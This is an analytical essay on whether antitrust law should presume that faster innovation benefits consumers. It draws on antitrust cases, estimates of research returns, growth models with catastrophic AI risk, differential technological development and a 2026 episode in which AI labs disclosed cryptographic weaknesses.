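Robert Bork and his allies judged consumer welfare by output, so on their view a practice that increases output must be good for consumers. Newman argues that output and welfare often move in opposite directions. Companies can raise output and lower welfare by misleading buyers, exploiting weaknesses in their judgment or pushing costs onto other people. For example, a drug company that hides a side effect sells more of the drug, and a factory that stops treating its waste can cut its prices and sell more. Conversely, an honest warning label may reduce sales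 and leave people better off. Companies can also hurt buyers without changing output, by charging more to people who will buy in any case.

Newman therefore wants courts to stop requiring plaintiffs to show that output fell and defendants to show that it rose. The change for defendants would help two AI laboratories accused of slowing down, because a drop in the number of new models would no longer rule out a justification. But it might not help them enough. Newman accepts consumer welfare as the goal for the sake of argument and challenges only how judges measure it, so a benefit to people who never buy a model might still not count.

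Defenders of the output test reply that judges need something they can observe. Hovenkamp thinks the main alternative, protecting the "competitive process", is a slogan that both the left and the right can support because it doesn't determine any outcomes. Jacobson accepts the competitive process as the goal but would still judge a practice mainly by its effect on output.

Hovenkamp's broad definition of output, which includes quality and innovation, answers some of Newman's examples. A drug with a hidden side effect is a worse drug, so selling more of it need not increase quality-adjusted output. But output was an attractive measure because it was simple, and it loses much of that simplicity when a judge has to adjust for quality.

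Output is probably the best measure a court has of the benefits of most products, but it is least reliable for dangerous ones. It tends to overstate their benefits, especially when buyers underestimate the danger or other people bear it, because sales are higher in those cases.

### Inventions that exclude rivals

When a company acting alone introduces a new product, courts rarely question whether the product is an improvement. The leading case is *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak* (1979). In 1972 Kodak, which dominated the American film and camera markets, launched a pocket camera and a new film made for it. Berkey, a smaller rival camera maker, complained that Kodak should have disclosed the new format in advance so that competitors could have compatible cameras ready.

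The federal appeals court in New York rejected that claim, holding that even a monopolist may generally bring out a product "whenever and however it chooses". Berkey had also argued that the new film was in some ways worse than the old one. The court answered that nobody could reliably say which of two products was superior, and that judges should rely on what customers chose, as long as the choice was free. The ruling gives a single laboratory broad freedom over when to release a model and leaves customers to judge its quality.

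*Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010) concerned devices that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through a sensor, usually clipped to a finger. As an important patent neared expiration, Tyco redesigned its system by moving a memory chip from the monitor into the sensor. Cheaper sensors from other companies would not work with the new monitors. A group of hospitals and other health care providers sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for Tyco. The redesign let hospitals use new kinds of sensors without replacing their monitors. The court held that a design change that gives customers a new benefit is lawful unless the company does something else anticompetitive. It refused to weigh the size of the benefit against the damage to competition, because it thought judges had no workable way to do so.

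Other courts have been less deferential. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Microsoft for building its web browser into Windows in ways that made the browser hard to remove and that Microsoft had not justified. Lawyers sometimes call a design change that a company uses to exclude rivals "predatory innovation". The term has little to do with physical danger. In a 1998 case, an appeals court upheld a jury's finding that the medical company C.R. Bard had acted unlawfully by altering its biopsy gun, a device for taking tissue samples, so that competitors' needles no longer fitted. The complaint was not that the altered gun injured patients.

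By contrast, an AI model might leave rivals free to compete and please its customers, but also help criminals break into hospitals. Under *Allied Orthopedic*, its new abilities would count as a benefit to customers. Even a court willing to balance would weigh that benefit only against harm to competition, and would not consider the break-ins.

### Antisocial and toxic innovation

*Antisocial Innovation* (Buccafusco and Weinstein, 2024) sorts the harms inventions cause into harms to individuals, the environment, competition, workers, privacy and society. Of these, antitrust enforcers have clear authority only over harm to competition. They have some authority over harm to workers when employers restrict competition for their labor.

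In an earlier summary of the article, Buccafusco and Weinstein call innovation "a form of civic religion" in the United States, where the law directs billions of dollars a year toward producing more of it. They accept that some inventions, such as the polio vaccine, are plainly good, but think many are neutral or worse. They recommend policy changes and explore wider use of regulation before an invention causes harm.

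Inventions are hard to regulate before people have used them, because that is when regulators know least about them. Drug regulators can do it because companies can test a drug on volunteers first, though the testing delays good drugs along with bad ones. Nobody can run a comparable trial of how millions of people, some of them criminals, will use a general-purpose technology.

The competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke use the term "toxic innovation" more narrowly. In INET's *Beware of Toxic Innovation*, they recall that they were optimistic about digital innovation when the European Commission asked them to study it in 2017, but that their findings unsettled them. Ezrachi and Stucke (2022) argue in *Toxic Innovation in the Digital Economy* that the leading technology companies design their products to extract value from users and businesses, and crush the start-ups that might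 have offered something better.

Ezrachi and Stucke want officials to consider an innovation's value, the incentives behind it and the diversity of innovators when designing and enforcing policy. They also recommend investing in cities as sources of invention. Antitrust enforcers now assume that innovations are valuable, so asking whether they are would be a significant change.

It would also require officials to decide which inventions are valuable, and people disagree about that. Manne (2021), in *Should Antitrust Enforcement Account for Socially Desirable, but Otherwise Anticompetitive, Objectives?*, had already made a broader complaint about proposals to use antitrust against problems such as weak privacy and fake news. He argued that few of them rest on solid evidence, and fewer still are backed by serious analysis of whether flaws in enforcement caused the problem or whether changing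 enforcement would help.

Ezrachi and Stucke attribute harmful innovation largely to companies with too much power, so they see more competition as part of the solution. That explanation fits a platform that suppresses a useful rival better than it fits a dangerous AI model that several laboratories are racing to build. More independent inventors would widen the range of useful ideas, but they would also make it more likely that someone builds the dangerous model. Buccafusco and Weinstein's term covers such a model no matter how competitive the market is, but the term has no established place in antitrust law.

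### Leaving the harm to other laws

American antitrust law protects competition in harmful products as long as they are legal to sell. Taxes, age limits, product regulators and lawsuits by injured people are supposed to reduce the harm. This approach follows from the Supreme Court's refusal, in the engineers' case, to make an exception for dangerous products.

The division of labor has advantages. In Hemel's beer market, a tax achieves everything the monopoly does, and the money goes to the public. The FDA has scientists who can help it estimate how many smokers will switch to an e-cigarette and how many teenagers will take it up.

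But the other laws may come late. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of American Tobacco, which had controlled most of the country's cigarette trade. Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009. For those 98 years, the federal government had a law to keep cigarette companies competing, but no agency with general authority over what they put in their cigarettes. *Would Big Tobacco Have Been Better?* presents a model in which a monopoly can sometimes be better than competition because smoking harms others.

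## Does faster innovation leave people better off, and when would danger reverse that?

Legal writers rarely defend the claim that faster innovation benefits buyers, but economists have tried for decades to measure the benefits of innovation. Their estimates are large enough to support the presumption for most products. But the estimates come from a period when no new technology caused a worldwide catastrophe, and a few researchers have built models that allow for one.

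### Who gains from research

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, and that consumers got most of the rest. He based the estimate on productivity growth and profits in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. A company that cuts the cost of a product by a dollar can keep the dollar until rivals copy the method. Then the price falls, and customers get the dollar.

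If an inventor keeps the average share of an innovation's value that Nordhaus estimated, dropping a project that would have earned the inventor $1 million in extra profit costs everyone else about $44 million. Nordhaus inferred that share from economy-wide figures and did not follow individual inventions, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the conclusion that the share is small.

Research also gives other companies ideas, though it takes customers from some of them. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They used American companies' patents to measure how similar their technology was, and the industries they sold in to measure how similar their products were. To help tell cause from coincidence, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research, which can raise a company's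 research spending even if its prospects haven't changed. They found that an extra dollar of research earned society about 55% a year and the company about 21%. Using data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) found in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that the ratio of social to private returns had grown from about three to about four.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, took the whole economy at once. They imagined that a country stopped all research for one year and then carried on with exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research budget, but it would reach every later level of income a year late. The benefit of research per dollar spent is therefore

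(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less people value a gain for each year they wait), and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of national income. For the United States, they used growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7%, which gives $13.30 for every dollar.

This method counts failed projects, because total research spending includes their costs. When one company takes customers from another, the gain and loss cancel out in the national figures. The method's weak point is the assumption that research causes all productivity growth. Jones and Summers tested several corrections; some lower the estimate and others raise it.

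| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Growth also requires new buildings and equipment, counted as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| Longer lives count as income (conservative version) | $15.80 |

Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative figure. Even if half of all productivity growth cost nothing and did not come from research or investment, the $4 in the table would fall only to $2, still twice the cost.

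These are averages over all research, but a merger or an agreement between rivals changes the pace of only a few projects. Jones and Summers argue that the return on an additional project is probably high too, because most of the value goes to people other than the inventor and investors are bad at predicting which projects will produce it. They mention a venture capital firm whose partners' first ratings of start-ups barely predicted which would succeed.

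Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, made its own estimate of the returns to innovation, building on Jones and Summers's method. It concluded that some work to speed up innovation, such as promoting better science policy, would probably deserve its funding, but it remained fairly skeptical that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

In the same thought experiment, stopping all innovation for a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, would cost about $10.8 trillion in today's money and save about $0.8 trillion in research spending. Two AI laboratories that slowed down would delay only a small part of that innovation, and their competitors might make up some of the difference.

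### What people have gained from AI

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth $97 billion to American consumers in the previous year. They asked people how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The average was $98, which they multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users. The main AI developers had taken in about $7 billion from these products in the United States, so users got most of the value, much as Nordhaus would have predicted.

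That survey measured the value of having AI at all. If the next model is delayed, users miss out only on its improvement over the model they already have.

AI is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year.

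Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given level of performance. They suggest that the first company to reach it can charge a premium for a short time, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, an agreement among rivals to slow down could make buyers wait longer for a new model and then pay the premium for longer. However, Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI is worth at work. Falling prices also help everyone who uses the technology, including people who want to break into a hospital's computers.

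Driverless cars are a good example of how delaying innovation can lead to more deaths. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles, researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving and halve the deaths on those miles, about 2,000 more people would die for each year of delay, including some pedestrians who had never bought a ride.

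The Waymo paper covers too few miles to measure the effect on deaths directly. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had no more than one over the distance the paper studied. The figures also come from a company that began as a Google project in 2009 and tested its cars for years before carrying passengers without a driver. Waymo's rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later closed the service. Waymo's record is evidence that a carefully tested car saves lives, but not that skipping some of the tests would have saved more.

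### What the averages leave out

National income measures what people buy and sell. Jones and Summers's reasons that their estimate may be too high include slow benefits, the cost of equipment and ideas that come for free, but not damage to people outside the sale. When they count longer lives, their figures include some of this damage, because deaths from car crashes or dirty air lower life expectancy, but the figures still omit dangers that have not yet killed anyone.

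Rare disasters can therefore be missing from decades of good data. Suppose a technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a loss of $1,000 trillion. Its expected cost is $1 trillion a year, yet there is a 93% chance that 70 years will pass without a disaster. An economist who measured the technology's benefits over those 70 years would probably record none of this cost, and if a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

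The averages also limit the loss from a failed research project to what the company spent on it, and Jones and Summers include those losses. The danger here comes from projects that succeed, because a working method for making a deadly virus could cause damage vastly greater than the cost of the research.

Jones and Summers explain the high returns partly by the fact that knowledge lasts. Mathematicians developed calculus once, and people have used it ever since. But knowledge of how to make a weapon lasts just as long, and a company can't take back an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. With most products, a recall or a lawsuit can correct a mistake. When nobody can undo the harm, it is more important to get the decision right the first time, and the information people might gain by waiting is more valuable.

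### Models that include the danger

Several researchers have included the risk of catastrophe in models of economic growth. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how slowing down affects that risk.

Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* in 2024. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

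As people grow richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption. They should stop accepting a 1% risk of losing everything for a 10% gain in consumption when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain then only equals the expected loss. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

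| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with the start | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Economists use all three values, so reasonable people could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or almost none. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that if AI also lowers death rates, Jones's model can justify a much larger total risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra purchases do.

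Because AI never gets safer in this example, waiting ten years to start would postpone both the danger and the benefits without changing the balance between them. Charles Jones is therefore asking how much AI to accept, not how fast to develop it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first circulated in 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be dangerous. Waiting is useful because people learn about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may not be able to go back. The best policy in the model is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster has happened. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all of the damage.

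Acemoglu and Lensman also found that it can be better for a more productive technology to be adopted more slowly than a less productive one. This happens if the possible damage grows in proportion to productivity, as it might if the features that make an AI model useful to companies also make it useful to criminals. Antitrust officials would normally treat a bigger improvement as a stronger reason for faster adoption.

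This conclusion depends on people learning while they wait. If they can discover a technology's dangers only by using it, they would learn very little from a long delay before any use. Gradual adoption partly solves this, since a few industries can try the technology before the rest depend on it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the innovation economist Matt Clancy, weighs the gains in health and income from science against the risk that advances in biology may let more people create dangerous viruses. Clancy considered what would happen if science stopped for a year and this more dangerous period, the "time of perils," began a year later. He took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament whose participants included specialists and people with good records of predicting world events.

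Clancy found that the benefits of science clearly exceeded the expected harm, even with more frequent and deadlier pandemics, if he set aside the possibility that engineered viruses would end civilization. Once he included that possibility, the answer depended on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued people in the distant future. Specialists' estimates of the chance of extinction were around a hundred times those of forecasters with strong track records. Data on past returns to research cannot settle this disagreement, because the two groups could accept the same history and still disagree about the future risk.

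Clancy also considered whether science might eventually end the period of danger, for example by providing better protection against new viruses. In that case, speeding up science might shorten the period.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell started from the premise that stopping growth is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Growth can reduce the danger by producing better protection sooner. It can also make people rich enough to spend more on safety, much as richer countries tend to spend more on clean air. Aschenbrenner and Trammell concluded that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

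Suppose a civilization needs 100 years to pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 9.5%. If people develop technology twice as fast and spend only 50 years in the stage, the total falls to about 4.9%. But if moving faster also makes people careless and raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total over those 50 years is about 14%, which is higher than at the slower pace.

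This result is strongest for dangers that last as long as a stage of technology, such as the risk of nuclear war. It is weaker for dangers that come from building something new. If the main risk from a powerful AI model is that its developers release it before they understand it, they face that risk once no matter how quickly they build it, and rushing probably increases it.

**Nick Bostrom** compared those two kinds of danger. Bostrom is well known for warning about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he considers here only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging, so that people could expect to live another 1,400 years, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy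 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to about 33%.

A choice can raise average life expectancy and still be terrible. Killing 97% of people for certain would count as an improvement by this measure if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models are more cautious. They account for people valuing their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and for safety research making a later launch less dangerous.

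If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year that a launch is delayed. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of success. Waiting a year lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 percentage points (2.5% of 80%), so a year of safety research must raise the chance of success by about 2 points to justify the wait. Bostrom found that the best delay was usually less than ten years unless the initial risk was very high and safety research was slow. Very slow research was a reason to launch early, because waiting brought little benefit, but with extreme risk and almost no progress it was better never to launch.

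The results change if future generations count. Bostrom notes that most earlier studies did count them, including one of his own from 2003, which showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of extinction. His reasoning about people alive now implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, but the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, replied in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

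### How much danger would a delay have to remove?

A simple formula is enough to show what someone defending a delay would have to prove. Let T be the length of the delay in years and b the benefit lost in each year. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which the delay lowers the catastrophe's probability. The delay pays if

d × L > b × T

Suppose the delay lasts one year and costs Americans $200 billion. That is about twice what Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated generative AI was worth to American consumers in all of 2024, so it is a high estimate for delaying a single generation of models. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans. If each life is valued at $13 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, the loss is about $4,290 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile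 if d is more than about 0.005%, or 1 in 21,000.

This result doesn't depend on the size of the population. The delay costs each American about $600, which, at $13 million per life, is the value of avoiding a 1-in-21,000 chance of death. An American's chance of dying on the road in a single year is more than twice as high.

If the delay also costs 100,000 lives, perhaps because AI would have helped doctors find treatments sooner, those lives add $1.3 trillion to the cost at $13 million each. The threshold for d then rises to about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,900. Counting only the $200 billion that subscribers lose could therefore understate the cost of a delay by a factor of seven.

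Smaller disasters are much harder to use as a reason for delay.

| Loss that the delay might prevent | Required d if the delay costs $200 billion | Required d if it also costs 100,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in damage from a cyberattack | Impossible | Impossible |
| 100,000 deaths | 15% | Impossible |
| 10 million deaths | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| 330 million deaths | 0.005% | 0.035% |

Even if a one-year delay fully prevented a single $50 billion cyberattack, it would cost more than the attack. If the model would cause that much damage every year, b should be $50 billion lower, because the delay also avoids a year of damage. The cost of waiting would then be lower but still well above zero.

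The result is sensitive to b. If frontier AI produced a quarter of American growth, a year's delay might cost $2.7 trillion by Jones and Summers's method. The threshold for the largest catastrophe would then be about 0.06% even if no one died because of the delay. Counting the rest of humanity or later generations as victims would instead lower the threshold, unless they also lost as much per person from the delay as Americans did.

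Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how likely people think the danger is. Someone who puts the chance of the largest catastrophe at 1% could accept the more expensive delay if it cut that chance by about one twenty-eighth, but someone who puts it at 0.01% should reject the delay even if it eliminated the danger.

### Does waiting lower the risk at all?

Although 0.035% is a small number, a sensible delay could still fail the test, because d can be zero. In Jones and Summers's imaginary year without research, every invention, including the dangerous ones, arrives a year late and otherwise unchanged. People would get an extra year before any catastrophe, which has some value, but the catastrophe would be just as likely.

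For d to be positive, someone has to use the delay productively. Hospitals might repair their software, or researchers might find a way to stop a model from helping with attacks. If two laboratories agreed to wait a year and then spent it on marketing, they would delay the benefits and achieve very little in return.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a powerful system, because they can then study the system itself. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build the system quickly and pause before releasing it widely. If he is right, a year's pause after the system is built could reduce the danger far more than a year's delay in development, while customers would wait about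 as long either way.

Bostrom's plan assumes that developers can study a powerful system without losing control of it and that competitors will let them take the time, but neither is certain. He also argues that a pause should depend on evidence rather than a fixed date, so that developers can keep testing a system, release it soon if it passes, and wait longer if it fails.

Delay can even raise the risk if it makes a careless laboratory more likely to finish first. Suppose two careful laboratories would each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with their next model, and a careless third would have a 2% chance. If only the first to finish matters, and the careless laboratory has a 20% chance of being first, the overall risk is 1.2%.

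The careful laboratories agree to wait a year and use the time to cut their own risk to 0.8%. If the careless laboratory now has a 50% chance of finishing first, the overall risk rises by 0.2 percentage points to 1.4%, and the delay fails the test, which requires a reduction of at least 0.035 points. If the careless laboratory's chance rises only to 25%, the overall risk falls by 0.1 points to 1.1%, and the delay passes easily.

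Whether this delay is a good idea depends on how the third laboratory responds, and hardly at all on the value of a life or a subscription. Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military work, or developers might save up chips and better methods and then advance suddenly when the pause ends. A pause might also come too early, achieve nothing and leave people unwilling to try another when they need it. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, so his list is a reason to examine a proposed delay closely, but not evidence that delays usually fail.

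Researchers have good data on the benefits of innovation but almost none on how its speed affects danger, because nobody has observed the same powerful technology arriving at two different speeds. The best evidence that a delay would reduce danger would be specific to that delay, such as a list of known weaknesses, a plan for repairing them and some reason to think that competitors could not release similar technology in the meantime.

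### The case for presuming anyway

The most practical argument for the presumption is that officials and judges make mistakes. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who soon became a federal judge, made the classic case in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). A court can wrongly condemn a useful practice or wrongly allow a harmful one. Easterbrook thought the first mistake was usually worse, because other companies have to obey the ruling and the benefit may be gone for good. If a court wrongly leaves a monopoly alone, he argued, the monopoly's high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring them down. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Trinko* when it warned against mistakenly condemning companies for competing hard.

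Easterbrook's argument about business practices also works for inventions. Suppose companies are about to launch 1,000 products, of which 990 are worth $1 billion each to society and 10 each do $5 billion in damage. If officials let everything through, society gains $940 billion. If they judge every product and are right 90% of the time, they stop 9 of the harmful products but also 99 of the good ones, and society gains $886 billion, which is $54 billion less.

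In this example, presuming that every product is good works better than judging each one as long as each harmful product does less than $11 billion in damage. Above that, the 9 disasters that officials prevent outweigh the 99 good products they stop. If each harmful product does $50 billion in damage, judging every product leaves society with $841 billion, compared with $490 billion for letting everything through. For phones, films and most software, the damage is probably well below $11 billion, and officials might be right much less than 90% of the time. It is then better to presume that such products are good than to investigate each one.

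Even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill millions of people could outweigh the loss of many products. Easterbrook argued that courts should risk allowing harmful conduct rather than risk banning useful conduct, because a monopolist's high prices attract competitors who bring prices down. That reasoning fails for a dangerous AI model, because its profits attract competitors who build more dangerous models. The model's sales won't fall when it harms people who aren't its customers. The victims might sue, but no company could pay for millions of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make its managers careful enough.

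Other regulators can make it safe to presume that faster innovation benefits consumers, as the FDA did for the Pompe drugs. The presumption is least reliable for a product that no other regulator checks, that nobody can withdraw, and whose worst harm would fall on people who didn't buy it.

Even then, dropping the presumption helps only if officials can tell dangerous products from the rest. Suppose 1 product in 1,000 is dangerous and officials are right 90% of the time. They will probably stop the dangerous product, but they will also stop about 100 good ones. They could do much better by looking only at products with a specific warning sign. If 5 of the 1,000 products had the sign, including the dangerous one, officials with the same accuracy would stop fewer than one good product on average. For an AI model, the sign might be that it broke into a well-defended computer network during a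 test. Officials would then know that the model was dangerous, but they would still have to find out whether a delay would make it less so.

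## What is differential technological development, and how does it judge speed?

Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial potential, since no ban could be fully enforced in a world of many independent countries. But he thought people had some influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

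In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally, though it might be useful in other ways. On this view, whether an invention should come sooner depends on what else will arrive before it.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* addresses the objection that slowing a technology is futile because someone will build it anyway. The Effective Altruism Forum post *differential technological development* quotes what he called the technological completion conjecture: as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology can provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when. In a passage reproduced in the online guide *differential technology development*,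 Bostrom wrote that a technology's effects also depend on who develops it, when and in what context, and that funding can change those circumstances.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues followed in 2022 with a long academic treatment, *Differential technology development*. They suggested that the principle could guide research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate policy. According to their forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they had considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing". That name is clumsier but emphasizes order more clearly.

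People can apply the principle by delaying a dangerous technology, for instance by withholding money or instructions. They can also develop protection against it, either built into the technology, like a car's brakes, or separate, like a vaccine. Or they can substitute a safer technology that does the same job. *Differential technology development* gives the example of low-emission technologies, which already receive preference over dirtier ones. An antitrust official would normally welcome protection and substitutes, because they are new products competing for customers. Only delay looks like harm to consumers, and it usually becomes a legal problem only when rivals merge or agree to delay.

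Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in a 2023 essay. He called his philosophy "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralized, democratic and differential. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes it as combining attitudes to technology that people often think conflict.

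In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the philosophy by showing what goes wrong when each part is missing. Acceleration that ignores defense leaves people at constant risk of a catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers to protect them from one. Defense under central control is risky because the people in control may cause the disaster themselves. Defense without acceleration gives up the large benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats get ahead. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because buildings already filter their air and people already carry pocket air testers. Enough of them put on masks when the testers detect the virus, or stay home when they test positive.

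### What arrives first

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 4 and the protection against it in year 7, with a 3% chance of disaster in each of the three years between. The chance of avoiding disaster for all three years is 0.97³, or about 91.3%, so the total chance of disaster is about 8.7%.

Suppose also that customers want to buy both technologies. The table shows how changes in timing would affect the danger, and whether an antitrust official would see innovation as faster or slower.

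| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of disaster | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 7 | 8.7% | – |
| Both arrive two years later | Year 6 | Year 9 | 8.7% | Slower |
| Only the danger arrives two years later | Year 6 | Year 7 | 3% | Slower |
| Only the protection arrives three years earlier | Year 4 | Year 4 | 0% | Faster |
| All development runs at half speed | Year 8 | Year 14 | 16.7% | Slower |
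| All development runs at double speed | Year 2 | Year 3.5 | 4.5% | Faster |

Antitrust officials judge innovation by its speed, while supporters of differential technological development look at the order in which technologies arrive. Both can welcome getting a protective technology earlier. They disagree about whether to delay only the dangerous one. That delay cuts the risk by almost two-thirds but makes customers wait two years for something they want.

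A uniform slowdown can fail both tests. If the dangerous technology and the protective one both arrive two years late, customers lose two years of use, and the risk is delayed but no smaller. Halving the speed of all development is worse, because it also doubles the time between the arrival of the two technologies.

An agreement between AI laboratories could have any of these effects. If the laboratories paused work on stronger models while hospitals kept repairing their systems, the pause would delay only the danger. But if the hospitals were relying on those models to find weak points, it would delay the repairs too. The agreement might be worded the same way in both cases, so its text alone would not show whether it made anyone safer.

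*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives another reason to doubt that slower science is safer. Suppose large organizations use the latest science to protect people, while small groups that might attack them are T years behind. If scientific capabilities grow at a rate g each year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to

(1 + g)<sup>T</sup>

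With a 20-year lag, that expression equals about 1.49 at 2% annual growth and 2.19 at 4%. Faster science puts the defenders further ahead, even if most discoveries are more useful for attack than for defense.

AI could weaken this effect by helping small groups catch up. If it gave them half the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the two figures would be about 1.20 and 1.37, and if it gave them all of those capabilities, growth would make no difference. The argument also assumes that defenders use what they know, since a government that knows how to make a vaccine doesn't protect anyone until it has made some.

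### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect a newer set of US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

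Here the dangerous technology is a method of attack, and the protective technology is the newer standards. The companies tried to delay the attack method and speed up the switch to the newer standards. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. They also brought forward the switch for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

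Three days after the US government called for a faster changeover, eight companies backed that call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the two laboratories. Several of the eight compete with one another, but urging customers to adopt a protective technology sooner is hard to describe as a restriction on output.

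Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said organizations should assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). These two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was calmer, wanting organizations with sensitive data to hurry but recommending a "measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

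Otto also reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Suppose criminals discover the same weaknesses at the start of 2028. The two laboratories would already have changed over if they kept to their plans. An agency that waited until the start of its deadline year would be exposed for two years under the new deadline, compared with seven under the old one.

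Protection can also arrive too late for information that adversaries have already intercepted. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They could store these messages and decrypt them once they have a method, even if the sender has switched to better encryption by then. Only a delay in the method of attack can help protect those messages. The example of years 4 and 7 is too simple to show this, because it assumes that protection ends all of the danger as soon as it arrives.

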